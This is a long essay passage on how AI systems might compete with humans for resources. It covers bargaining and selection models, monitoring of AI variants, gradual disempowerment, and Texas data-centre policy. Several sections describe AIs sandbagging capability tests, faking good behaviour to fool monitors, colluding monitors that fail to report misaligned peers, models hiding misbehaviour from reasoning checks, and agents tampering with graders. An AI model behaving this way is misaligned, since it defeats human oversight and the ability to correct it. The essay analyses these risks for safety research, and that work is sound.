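Here *g* is how fully the AI achieves its goal, from 0 to 1, *c* is the weight people put on control, and ρ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI. If *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the AI needs an α of 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.67 when ρ is 1. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about humans, because it has more to lose by accepting it. Unlike in the earlier formula, the required α does not approach 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

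As Mohseni reports, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that if AIs had legal rights to own property and make contracts, they and humans could benefit from repeated trade. An AI with property to lose has a reason to follow the law, but that reason weakens as trade becomes less valuable to it. Suppose an AI gains 10 units a year from trade and values each year 5% less than the one before. Trading forever is worth 200 units to it, so it won't break the law to seize 100 units once if doing so would end the trade. If it learns to do most of what humans do and its yearly gain falls to 4 units, trade is worth only 80 units, so it will break the law to seize the 100.

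Salib and Goldstein do not address the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal would therefore suit a period when AIs are powerful but still depend on humans. That period could be long, and people could use it to learn how to make AIs care about humans. But the rights would still be in force when it ended, and by then AIs might own a great deal.

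### Promises made early

While humans still have leverage, they could demand promises about what happens later. But a party that expects to become stronger has trouble making credible promises. Suppose humans now get 40 units and an AI gets 60. If humans let the AI develop further, there will be 1,000 units to share, and the AI promises them 100. They know that by then it will be strong enough to give them only 20, so they halt its development. A binding promise would have made both sides better off, with 100 units for humans and 900 for the AI.

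In an example of Mohseni's, making the AI care more about humans made things worse at first. Humans halted development, although both sides could have gained from continuing, in 65% of the possible futures when α was 0 and in 86% when it was 0.8. An AI that cares that much treats humans very well while it is weak, which gives them more to lose when it becomes strong. The share of futures with such a halt fell to 43% when α was 0.99 and to zero when it was 0.998.

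A device that made the AI keep its promises would solve the problem, but it would have to restrain a system that might one day outthink whoever enforced it. If the parties negotiate the device after the AI has become powerful, the terms will reflect that power, so Mohseni recommends building such devices while humans can still halt development. One AI's promise also doesn't bind its rivals, and Mohseni finds that AIs that give humans nothing can spread at the expense of those that share.

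People can use the threat of a halt only if they know how capable an AI has become. If they would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to an AI and that testers catch 60% of those that hide their ability. An AI that hides its ability then has a 40% chance of being allowed to continue, so hiding is worthwhile if its other drawbacks amount to less than 40 units. An AI that cares about humans has the same incentive, so catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was misaligned. Researchers have already got language models to underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

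Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If an AI needs electricity and a hundred identical companies can sell it, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A single group that controlled all the advanced chips could demand much more. In one of Mohseni's calculations, such a group makes up 5% of the population, and it stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an AI with an α of 0.81 to stay above their baseline even when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which is realistic for people who own no chips. These people would need either the AI or the owners of the chips to care about them.

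## How competition among AI systems affects the human share

AIs that care about everyone could lose most resources to AIs that don't. Companies constantly copy, alter and retire AI systems, and a system that keeps more of its earnings can expand faster. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources and earn 10% a year. One group reinvests all its earnings, while the other gives a tenth of them to people and so grows by 9% a year. After a century the sharing group holds 29% of the total, and after five centuries it holds 1%.

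People do not get poorer in this example, because the gifts also grow by 9% a year. But Earth's land and sunlight are fixed, and once the two groups are dividing them up, every hectare the sharing group loses reduces what it can give away.

### Wild animals and livestock

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will tend to make AIs selfish. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet all three, since many different systems exist, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

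None of this depends on DNA, and nobody has to intend it. Hendrycks expects the resulting AIs to be selfish because altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who return favours. He doubts that those circumstances will hold between people and AIs that surpass them in every way. Suppose a company tries two purchasing agents, one that always obeys the law and one that breaks it whenever the profit exceeds the likely fine. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and a company that looks only at earnings will then copy it.

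Boudry and Friederich reply that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve very differently from wild animals. AI developers borrow improvements from their competitors, whereas an animal inherits its traits mainly from its parents. Engineers also redesign whole systems with some idea of what a change will do, while wild species change mostly in small, undirected steps. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. Cattle became so numerous by suiting farmers rather than fighting them, and people and their livestock make up over 96% of the mass of all mammals.

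The comparison fits AI development today because companies, like breeders, decide which models to train and copy. How reassuring it is depends on what those companies want. A company would get rid of an agent that stole from it, but might copy one that outbid a thousand farmers for their land. Boudry and Friederich argue, by analogy with nuclear energy and aviation, that even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish AIs. But a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while the people who lose their food supply to an AI may never have been its customers.

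Boudry and Friederich accept part of the warning. They write that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI pay more attention to instrumental convergence than to selection. He argues that evolution has demonstrably produced selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

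Humans could also lose control of the selective breeding of AIs without any AI going feral. Boudry and Friederich think self-improving AIs might one day direct their own development, with selection serving the AIs' purposes instead of ours.

### When machines become the customers

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which humans no longer make the choices. It presents this as a possibility that people can work to avoid, not as a forecast.

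In the story, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They mean well, and pledge to donate their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main buyers of goods. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that harms people but not machines also increases. People protest, but by then they have little money and are a minority of voters. The world gives up farming, and within a few years most people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy. Machines kill people who revolt, but nobody set out to cause the other deaths.

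The story helps identify what would have to go wrong for the famine to happen, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Landowners would have to be free to sell cropland for other uses, the robots' charity would have to fail to reach hungry people, and governments would have to give robots the vote. A law that reserved cropland for food would prevent the famine if human voters could keep it in force.

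### Penalties for keeping everything

Mohseni, whose bargaining model treats AI as a single party, also considers what happens when there are many competing variants. An aligned variant leaves humans a share *x* of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

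σ × q < x

The left-hand side is the expected sanction. Suppose aligned variants give humans a tenth of their own resources, and a misaligned variant has a 40% chance of getting caught and losing half of what it has. The expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Misaligned variants then keep 80% of their resources on average and aligned ones keep 90%, so the misaligned ones die out. If the chance of detection fell to 10%, misaligned variants would keep 95% on average and displace the aligned ones.

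"Sanction" covers any loss, including losing customers or a developer's decision to retire a model, so the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe is one kind of sanction. Mohseni's formula shows how strong the sanction has to be. Awkwardly, it also implies that more generous AIs need more protection. If aligned variants left humans 30% of their resources, an expected sanction of 20% would no longer be enough.

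Detection becomes less reliable if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned AIs. With the same numbers as before, the chance of detection is 0.4 multiplied by the proportion of AIs that are still aligned:

| Misaligned AIs | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | Misaligned AIs then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.18 | Die out |
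| 30% | 28% | 0.14 | Die out |
| 50% | 20% | 0.10 | Stay at 50% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.06 | Take over |

The tipping point is at 50%. Under the same rules and penalty, a population that is 30% misaligned recovers by itself, but one that is 70% misaligned does not. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. This may be hard if only the newest AIs are capable enough to catch one another.

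Misaligned AI variants spread faster when their rivals leave more for humans. Suppose there are no sanctions, and an AI that keeps everything doubles its resources every year. If its rivals leave humans a tenth of their resources, its advantage over them doubles every 10 years. If they use all of the Sun's output except the sunlight that falls on Earth, its advantage takes about 2.2 billion years to double. Cropland alone takes up about a tenth of the Earth's land, so competition is much more dangerous to people while AIs are competing for the Earth's surface than it would be once AIs had spread through the solar system.

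Lo and Zhao find that harsher penalties can backfire when monitors make mistakes, whereas under Mohseni's formula they always help. In Lo and Zhao's example, the penalty is a cut in the number of copies an AI can make if monitors judge it to be selfish, and monitors misjudge one AI in ten. Serving humans reduces the number of copies an AI could otherwise make by 10%. An AI can also fake good behaviour, which always fools the monitors but reduces the number by 15%, or copy itself outside human control, which reduces it by 20%.

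Honest AIs make the most copies only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, openly selfish AIs make the most, and above it, fakers do. At a 90% penalty, fakers make 0.85 times as many copies as an AI with no costs, while honest AIs make 0.82 times as many because monitors wrongly punish a tenth of them. If better testing cut the monitors' errors to one AI in twenty, honest AIs in this example would make more copies than fakers even at a 100% penalty.

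Lo and Zhao point to signs that real systems respond in this way. When researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a test of their abilities, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Both cases show that faking is possible, though neither involved natural selection between AI lineages.

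### Why each AI would rather another one gave

Competition can reduce the human share even if every AI cares about people. If one AI feeds a village, every AI that wants the village fed gets what it wants, even if it contributed nothing. This makes feeding the village what economists call a *public good*, something everyone can benefit from whether or not they paid for it, and public goods usually get too little funding.

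Suppose two AIs each produce 50 of every 100 units of output. The kinder one would give until people had 20 units, and the other until they had 10. The kinder AI gives 20 and keeps 30. People then already have more than the other AI would have given them, so it gives nothing, keeps 50, and grows faster. Once the kinder AI produces less than 20 of every 100 units, it gives away everything it produces and stops growing. In the end, people get 10 units, almost all from the less kind AI. If that AI did not care about people at all, they would end up with almost nothing.

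Mohseni proves a general version of this. If even one AI with resources cares too little about humans to keep them above their pre-AI baseline on its own, the human share eventually falls to that baseline or below, however much the other AIs care. Mohseni therefore disagrees with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested that one well-aligned AI might be enough.

The result depends on AIs deciding separately and giving in every period. If they all care equally, they can each give the same fraction, so none falls behind. A tax on every AI would have the same effect, if someone could collect it. A patient AI could also keep everything for now, grow as fast as its rivals and give later. That might work for sharing out distant galaxies, but it wouldn't help people who need food this year.

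Mohseni also simulated a transition in which AI becomes steadily more capable and more independent of humans. At the start, 80% of the AIs cared about humans almost completely and only 1% did not care at all. When the mix of AIs was held fixed, average human welfare fell below the pre-AI baseline three quarters of the way through the transition. This happened 68% of the way through with slow selection between variants, and 29% of the way through with fast selection. The timing depends on the chosen settings, but in each case faster selection brought the decline forward.

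### Helping humans as insurance

Selection can also benefit people, because serving humans can insure an AI lineage against failures that hit all its copies at once, as Lo and Zhao found. Such a failure could affect many agents. For example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

In the model, each cycle of training and deployment either runs normally or has a failure of this kind. A copy that serves humans makes fewer new copies in a normal cycle, but humans are more likely to restore it after a failure.

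Suppose a failure happens once in 20 cycles, service costs a copy 10% of its growth, and humans restore every copy that served them and no others. The following figures show how large a lineage would be after 20 cycles that include one failure, leaving out growth that all lineages share:

| Copies that serve humans | Effect of 19 normal cycles | Effect of one failure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
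| None | × 1 | × 0 | 0 |
| 25% | × 0.62 | × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 50% | × 0.38 | × 0.5 | 0.19 |
| All | × 0.14 | × 1 | 0.14 |

A lineage whose copies never help grows fastest until the first failure destroys it, while one whose copies always help survives intact but grows slowly. The lineage in which half the copies help does best, much as a homeowner does better over a lifetime by buying some insurance than by buying none or spending everything on it. The better mix spreads even if the AIs do not understand why, because lineages that have it outgrow the others.

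When restoration is the only thing humans offer, selection favours a serving share of

f = p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle and *c* is the cost of serving humans. Accuracy, *s*, is the chance that humans restore a copy that served them, and 1 − *s* is the chance that they restore one that did not. The last term, *h*, is how well the lineage can restore itself, as a fraction of how well humans can restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no service at all. With failures in 2% of cycles and a cost of 10%, the results are:

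| Accuracy of human judgement | Self-repair compared with human repair | Share of copies serving humans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Machines' service to humans disappears if human judgement is less than about 86% accurate, even when the machines cannot repair themselves. It also disappears once machines can repair themselves about a fifth as well as humans can, even if human judgement is perfect. Selection could therefore stop favouring any service to people while machines still depended heavily on them.

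People can do better by also rewarding service in normal times. If they judge service with 95% accuracy and give the AIs they favour extra resources worth at least 11% of what a copy normally produces, the reward makes up for what a copy loses by serving, and selection favours lineages in which every copy serves. But people can offer this reward only if they have something useful to the AIs.

### How the insurance can lapse

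Lineages can invest in repairing themselves. Suppose each unit of resources spent on serving humans earns 10 units of restoration after a failure. In the model, once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than 10, selection abruptly switches to favouring lineages that stop serving humans and spend everything they set aside for protection on self-repair.

Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of engineers has to look after ten times as many machines, each machine gets a tenth of the help. If a lineage's self-repair was 2% as good as human repair before, it would now be 20% as good. With perfect human judgement and the costs above, the serving share would fall from 18% to less than 1%. Human help with repairs does not always shrink this way, because a single software patch can fix any number of copies.

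People may also stop checking which AIs helped them, because checking takes effort and people who don't check still benefit when it makes AIs behave better. Lo and Zhao model careful checking as an inherited trait that selection among humans can eliminate. This is the least realistic part of the model, since people can pay for inspectors through taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex. But inspection agencies also lose funding, especially when nothing has gone wrong for years.

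Even if selection keeps favouring some service, people may not get enough to survive. Suppose each serving copy does people two units of good and each selfish copy does them one unit of harm. When AIs vastly outnumber people, more than a third of the copies must serve for the net effect on people to be positive. With the costs and failure rates in the table, restoration alone could keep at most 20% of copies serving, so the human population would shrink towards zero.

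The machines can eliminate people only if they can grow without them. If the machines cannot repair themselves at all, a shrinking human population repairs them less, failures destroy more machines, and the human population recovers. Such machines could harm people badly and repeatedly, but could not eliminate them.

Between these extremes, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. A larger human population could repair more machines, which made serving humans more valuable to the machines. In 52% of runs, the human population grew enough within ten human generations for selection to favour machines that provided sufficient service. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the machines back and people prospered. In another, there was only one failure, and the machines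 multiplied too fast and people died out.

A human generation of good behaviour would be weak evidence that AIs will go on behaving well, because selection can change their behaviour slowly. In three other simulations, humans first used penalties to make nearly all AIs serve them and then lifted the penalties. One human generation later, at least 87% of the AIs' behaviour still served people. In the long run, selection favoured shares of 48%, 38% and 20%, and getting close to them typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, depending on the simulation.

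Nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c* or *h*, and Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are not quantitative forecasts. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems might foresee the pressures on them and respond deliberately.

### Machines with different physical needs

These models don't settle whether people can keep AI aligned by watching it closely enough. Supporters of substrate-needs convergence, the theory that any self-sustaining machine ecosystem will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, say that no amount of watching would be enough. *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives their reasoning. An AI that maintains itself must keep making replacement parts, so it must run mines, chemical plants and factories. Parts that happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help more such parts exist will become more common. Over time, the parts together will change the environment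 to suit machines.

Machines and people need different physical conditions. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, and computers run best when very cold, while human bodies need to stay near room temperature. *The convergent dynamic we missed* claims that no control system built into an AI could detect and correct most of the effects that the AI's parts have on the world. It concludes that such an AI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans", and estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

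The temperature example is weaker than it looks, because factories already melt silicon near towns and keep the heat inside the furnace. The conditions that matter are the ones machines need outside their own walls. *The convergent dynamic we missed* acknowledges that people can measure and control temperature and pressure, but says the real danger lies in innumerable subtler conditions. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody could ever control enough of these subtler conditions.

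A reader of the post suggested several ways an aligned superintelligence might do so. It could put most of its infrastructure on uninhabited planets. Many copies could keep checking one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. It could also change what it was made of, or shut itself down if it found that people would otherwise die. The reader pointed out that only one such method has to work.

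The author answered that checking for changed bits is much easier than checking for harmful interactions across a whole industrial system. Checks also create their own selection pressure, because they remove the harmful variants they can detect and leave the others to spread. This difficulty is real and resembles Lo and Zhao's finding about fakers, but it shows only that control is hard and could fail, not that it must fail. A dyke is under constant pressure from the river, yet it can protect people for centuries if they keep repairing it.

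The argument is stronger if a single failure would be permanent. If the chance of an irreversible failure were 1% per century, the chance of one within 10,000 years would be 63%. Any constant risk, however small, would eventually lead to such a failure.

Under Mohseni's formula, however, a partly misaligned population can return to full alignment as long as the remaining monitors still make misbehaviour unprofitable. Lo and Zhao find that if the least helpful AI in a population still serves people some of the time, selection can reduce service only to that AI's level until a copying error or a redesign produces a worse one. To show that selection will inevitably keep reducing service, supporters of the theory would have to show that worse variants must keep appearing faster than any monitors could remove them.

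## When people disagree about what AI should use resources for

People disagree about what counts as good service and which AIs to reward, but the models of competition treat humans as one side that agrees on both. People also want the same electricity for different things.

### Conflicts between people

In the online discussion *AI vs. Humans as Processors in an Environment*, BillTre describes people and AI systems as computing processes that compete for limited energy and water. jack action replies that AI systems have no needs of their own. If a data centre uses water that a town is short of, the need for water and the demand for AI both come from people, so the problem is how to manage resources. jack action thinks people would burn the plant down before they went thirsty to keep a machine running.

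This objection fits present AI well, since companies and their customers decide what data centres do. It doesn't cover an AI that pursues a goal nobody gave it. It also allows for plenty of conflict between people. As jack action concedes, a small population controlled by a larger outside group might run short of resources, though that would be "humans competing with other humans". Many disputes over data centres could take this form, because the people who use the AI often live far from the people who share its water and power lines.

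Suppose a town can get only 100 MWh of electricity a day. Its households want 60 MWh and a company wants 80 MWh for its data centre, so demand exceeds supply by 40 MWh. The town council, which represents the households, uses an AI owned by the company to divide the supply.

An AI aligned with its user, the council, would give the households 60 MWh and the data centre 40, while one aligned with its owner would give the households 20 and the data centre 80. Each AI does exactly what its principal wants. But the owner's AI leaves the households with 20 MWh for heating, the same as if a misaligned AI had taken the other 80 for its own project.

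### Choosing the weights

An AI aligned with everyone needs a rule for sharing the shortfall. One common approach is to add up both sides' preferences, giving each a weight. Suppose the AI minimises

w × x² + (1 − w) × y²

Here *x* is how far the households fall short of what they want, *y* is the same shortfall for the data centre, and *w* is the weight on the households, from 0 to 1. Squaring the shortfalls makes each missing MWh count more than the one before. The sum is lowest when w × x equals (1 − w) × y. Because the two shortfalls add up to 40, the households then go short by 40 × (1 − w).

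| Weight on households | Households get | Data centre gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 MWh | 40 MWh |
| 0.75 | 50 MWh | 50 MWh |
| 0.5 | 40 MWh | 60 MWh |
| 0 | 20 MWh | 80 MWh |

The council's AI behaves as if *w* were 1, and the company's AI behaves as if it were 0. The result of equal weighting depends on whether the AI counts groups, people or dollars, so equal weights are less neutral than they sound. If the AI counts the two groups equally, the households get 40 MWh. If it counts each person equally, and 900 people live in the town while 100 own the company, *w* is 0.9 and the households get 56 MWh. If it counts each dollar equally, and the households have a quarter of the money, they get 30 MWh.

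No calculation can settle which of these is right, because each reflects a view about whose interests matter and how much. An engineer can also make this choice without stating it, through the units used to measure harm. Deciding that a shortage in homes does three times as much harm as an equal shortage at the data centre has the same effect as setting *w* to 0.75. People have to choose a weight because energy is scarce. With 140 MWh, nobody would have to go short and they could leave the question unanswered.

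Weighted sums also reward exaggeration. If the company says it wants 100 MWh instead of 80, the apparent shortfall rises to 60 MWh. With equal weights, the AI then gives the data centre 70 MWh instead of 60 and the households 30 instead of 40.

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that human morality varies so much between people, situations and periods that a universally moral AI is an ill-defined idea. They draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who identified four basic ways people deal with one another. Each suggests a different way to divide the town's electricity. People who see themselves as one community would pool it, people who value balance would split it evenly, and people used to markets would sell it to the highest bidder. In a hierarchy, those in charge would decide, but would also owe protection to those below them.

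This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could find one division that everybody thinks best. Aligned objectives in the loosest sense don't require such a division. If the households can accept anything above 35 MWh and the company anything above 45, every weight between about 0.38 and 0.88 gives a result both can accept. People who disagree about the best division may also agree to let a vote decide.

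### The Texas pause

Texas has faced both exaggerated claims and disputed weights. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had received requests for 474 GW of new power. About 90% of this was for data centres, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's briefing *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of the new load would never come to Texas.

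On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that ERCOT responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large power users. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that ERCOT later ruled out approving any large data centre to come online before the November elections. But the commission let ERCOT continue processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

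In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in the top tier of its study and 158 projects totalling 127.9 GW in a second tier. It excluded another 373 projects, which had asked for 302.2 GW. The top tier alone equals more than 70% of the grid's record demand.

On 21 September, Abbott added a second pause by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. On 3 November he lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa. According to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, she had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, and both Democrats and Republicans had fought projects in their communities. Ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The agency was issuing permits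 again by 16 November.

The grid pause outlasted the permit pause, and as of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them a week later.

About 95% of the projects answered the audit, which had more than 250 questions, but the public may not see most of the answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and locations. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects had signalled that they were willing. An audit can expose exaggerated claims, but voters who can't see the figures will find it hard to judge how much they are giving up.

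### What data centres do to household bills

Data centres can raise the electricity bills of families who never use AI. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of 371 announced Texas data centres that would need 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh.

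Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and charges for power lines caused the other 32%. The most expensive power station that the grid needs at a given moment usually sets the wholesale price for all buyers. Suppose one group of stations can supply 80 megawatts at $20 per MWh and another can supply 40 megawatts at $50. If a data centre raises demand from 80 to 100 megawatts, everyone's price rises from $20 to $50.

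Large new customers can also lower average bills, because they help pay for lines and equipment that the grid needs anyway. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kWh, so it charges 10 cents per kWh to cover them. A data centre that buys another 250 million kWh and needs no new lines lowers the charge to 8 cents. But if the grid has to spend $50 million a year on new lines to serve it, the charge rises to 12 cents. The result depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has.

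Zhou and colleagues' model includes some of this benefit. When they left data centres out of the group of customers that shares transmission costs, the increase for households was 1.87 cents per kWh instead of 1.64. The data centres' contribution therefore saved households 0.23 cents per kWh, far too little to cancel the rise in wholesale prices. Allowing new gas power stations near the data centres helped more, cutting the increase to 0.92 cents. These figures come from a model of planned projects, so they do not measure how much data centres added to bills in 2025 or 2026.

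In November, the commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which data centres and other large users would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid. It would also set a minimum bill based on the peak demand in the contract, which would discourage companies from reserving power they don't expect to use. If Zhou and colleagues are right, though, such a contract wouldn't affect most of the cost to households, which comes from wholesale prices.

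### Why governments and companies have needed people

Texans have influence because they can vote out a governor and because the state's businesses need them as workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the influence people have as workers and customers has done more than they realise to make institutions serve them, and that AI could remove it without any AI seizing power.

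People keep economies and governments working for them in two ways. They steer institutions openly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

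Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from wages. Moving a tenth of households' electricity to data centres would raise 3 units in new tax, but it would also disrupt people's work and reduce wage tax revenue by a tenth, or 8 units. If automation later reduces wage tax revenue to 20 units, the same decision would still raise 3 units but lose only 2. The government would then gain revenue by moving the electricity, even if its officials cared about people as much as before.

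Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. This is only a tendency. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil.

Competition would push companies and countries to reduce human oversight, because those that insisted on it for every decision could lose to rivals that didn't. Culture could also change. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

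These changes could reinforce one another. For example, a company that grew rich from automation could lobby for laws that allowed more of it. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would make people depend on the state just when it no longer needed them. At worst, people could be outbid for land, energy and materials, and be able to afford any amount of entertainment but not heating. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

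### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human unless AIs come to own property. These owners could have AIs invest for them, and governments could tax whatever the AIs earned. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have strong reasons to prevent their own loss of power. With truthful AI advisers, they could foresee that loss and agree on a response. The essay estimates that all humans being disempowered while AI reliably does what people intend is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

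The essay makes a strong case that some people would keep their power, but this would not help a family that owned nothing. Owning shares also protects people less reliably than being able to work, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a shareholder with no job to go to may lose everything if the government stops enforcing her property rights.

It is less clear that people at the top would stay in control. Officials collect British taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. An AI that worked for a ministry might likewise serve the ministry's interests while ministers signed what it gave them. But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought and beheaded one king and drove another from the throne. Powerful people who noticed they were becoming figureheads would probably resist too.

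Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, centres his criticism of Kulveit and colleagues on conflict. He argues that they describe feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, and that their reaction could cause great upheaval before the most powerful systems exist.

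Texas fits this criticism. Data centres threatened to strain the grid, people objected, and the governor ordered a pause within months. But Texans still have jobs, pay taxes and vote, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about what happens after people have lost most of their economic importance. A successful protest in 2026 doesn't refute that claim, but it does suggest that people may still have time to protect their influence.

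### Growth as a goal

Kulveit and colleagues think that present institutions serve people fairly well. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that an economy whose goal is endless growth is already misaligned with human wellbeing and the environment. They think AI developed in such an economy will probably be misaligned too, because companies would in effect be training it to pursue exponential growth. A superintelligent AI might pursue that growth at humanity's expense.

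Their alternative comes from *post-growth* economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. Its supporters argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need, and that growth in rich countries is slowing anyway. O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximising with a stricter kind of satisficing than in the water pump example. A plan would have to meet several basic human needs at once while staying below limits on environmental damage, so one that delivered every pump could still fail if it emptied the store.

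They also propose taxes on environmental damage and caps on resource use, including limits on data centres' energy. The difference between a tax and a cap matters when AI is becoming more efficient. Suppose a data centre pays 10 cents per kWh for electricity and earns 30 cents from each kWh after costs other than electricity. A tax of 25 cents per kWh would make it stop buying. If it then doubled its efficiency and earned 60 cents from each kWh, it could pay the tax and start buying again. A cap would limit it to 40 MWh a day at either level of efficiency.

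An economist who favours growth could reply that GDP measures the value of goods and services, including nursing and software as well as steel. Britain's economy has grown since 2000 while its energy use has fallen, although some of the fall came from making fewer goods at home and importing more. Growth also lets poor people become richer without taking anything from others. In the town with 100 MWh, households can only get more electricity if the data centre gets less. A growing town could build another 40 MWh of supply, which would give both sides all they wanted. Most economists who favour growth would be happy to deal with pollution through the taxes that O'Neill and colleagues suggest.

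The economist could also question whether the AI has the same goal as the economy. Companies train AI systems to write programs and answer questions, and a company that wants to grow doesn't necessarily build an AI with growth as its objective. This is a fair point, but it only partly removes the concern, because the company can keep placing orders, as with the pumps. Similarly, building more supply ends the town's shortage only if the data centre's demand is still 80 MWh when the new supply is ready.

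Someone would also have to decide how much is enough. O'Neill and colleagues want to leave this to public deliberation, for example in citizens' assemblies. They add that advanced AI might remove an old objection to planned economies, that nobody could do the necessary calculations. The economist would answer that planners also need to know how much people really want things, and that anyone who gains by exaggerating has a reason to mislead an AI planner too. Prices discourage this, because a company that asks for more electricity than it needs has to pay for the excess.

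## Whether using energy better would give AI a moral claim to it

Prices direct electricity to whoever will pay the most for it. Some people think that energy ought to go to whoever can do the most with it, and that AI should therefore get it once AI can do more with each joule than people can. This is a moral claim, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI could take the energy.

### Intelligence, output and welfare

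Suppose a village has 10 kWh to spare on a winter night. A computer could use it to prove a theorem, a workshop to make $5 worth of tools, or an old man to heat his bedroom. The computer would produce the most intelligence and the workshop the most economic output. The old man would gain the most *welfare*, meaning how well his life goes for him.

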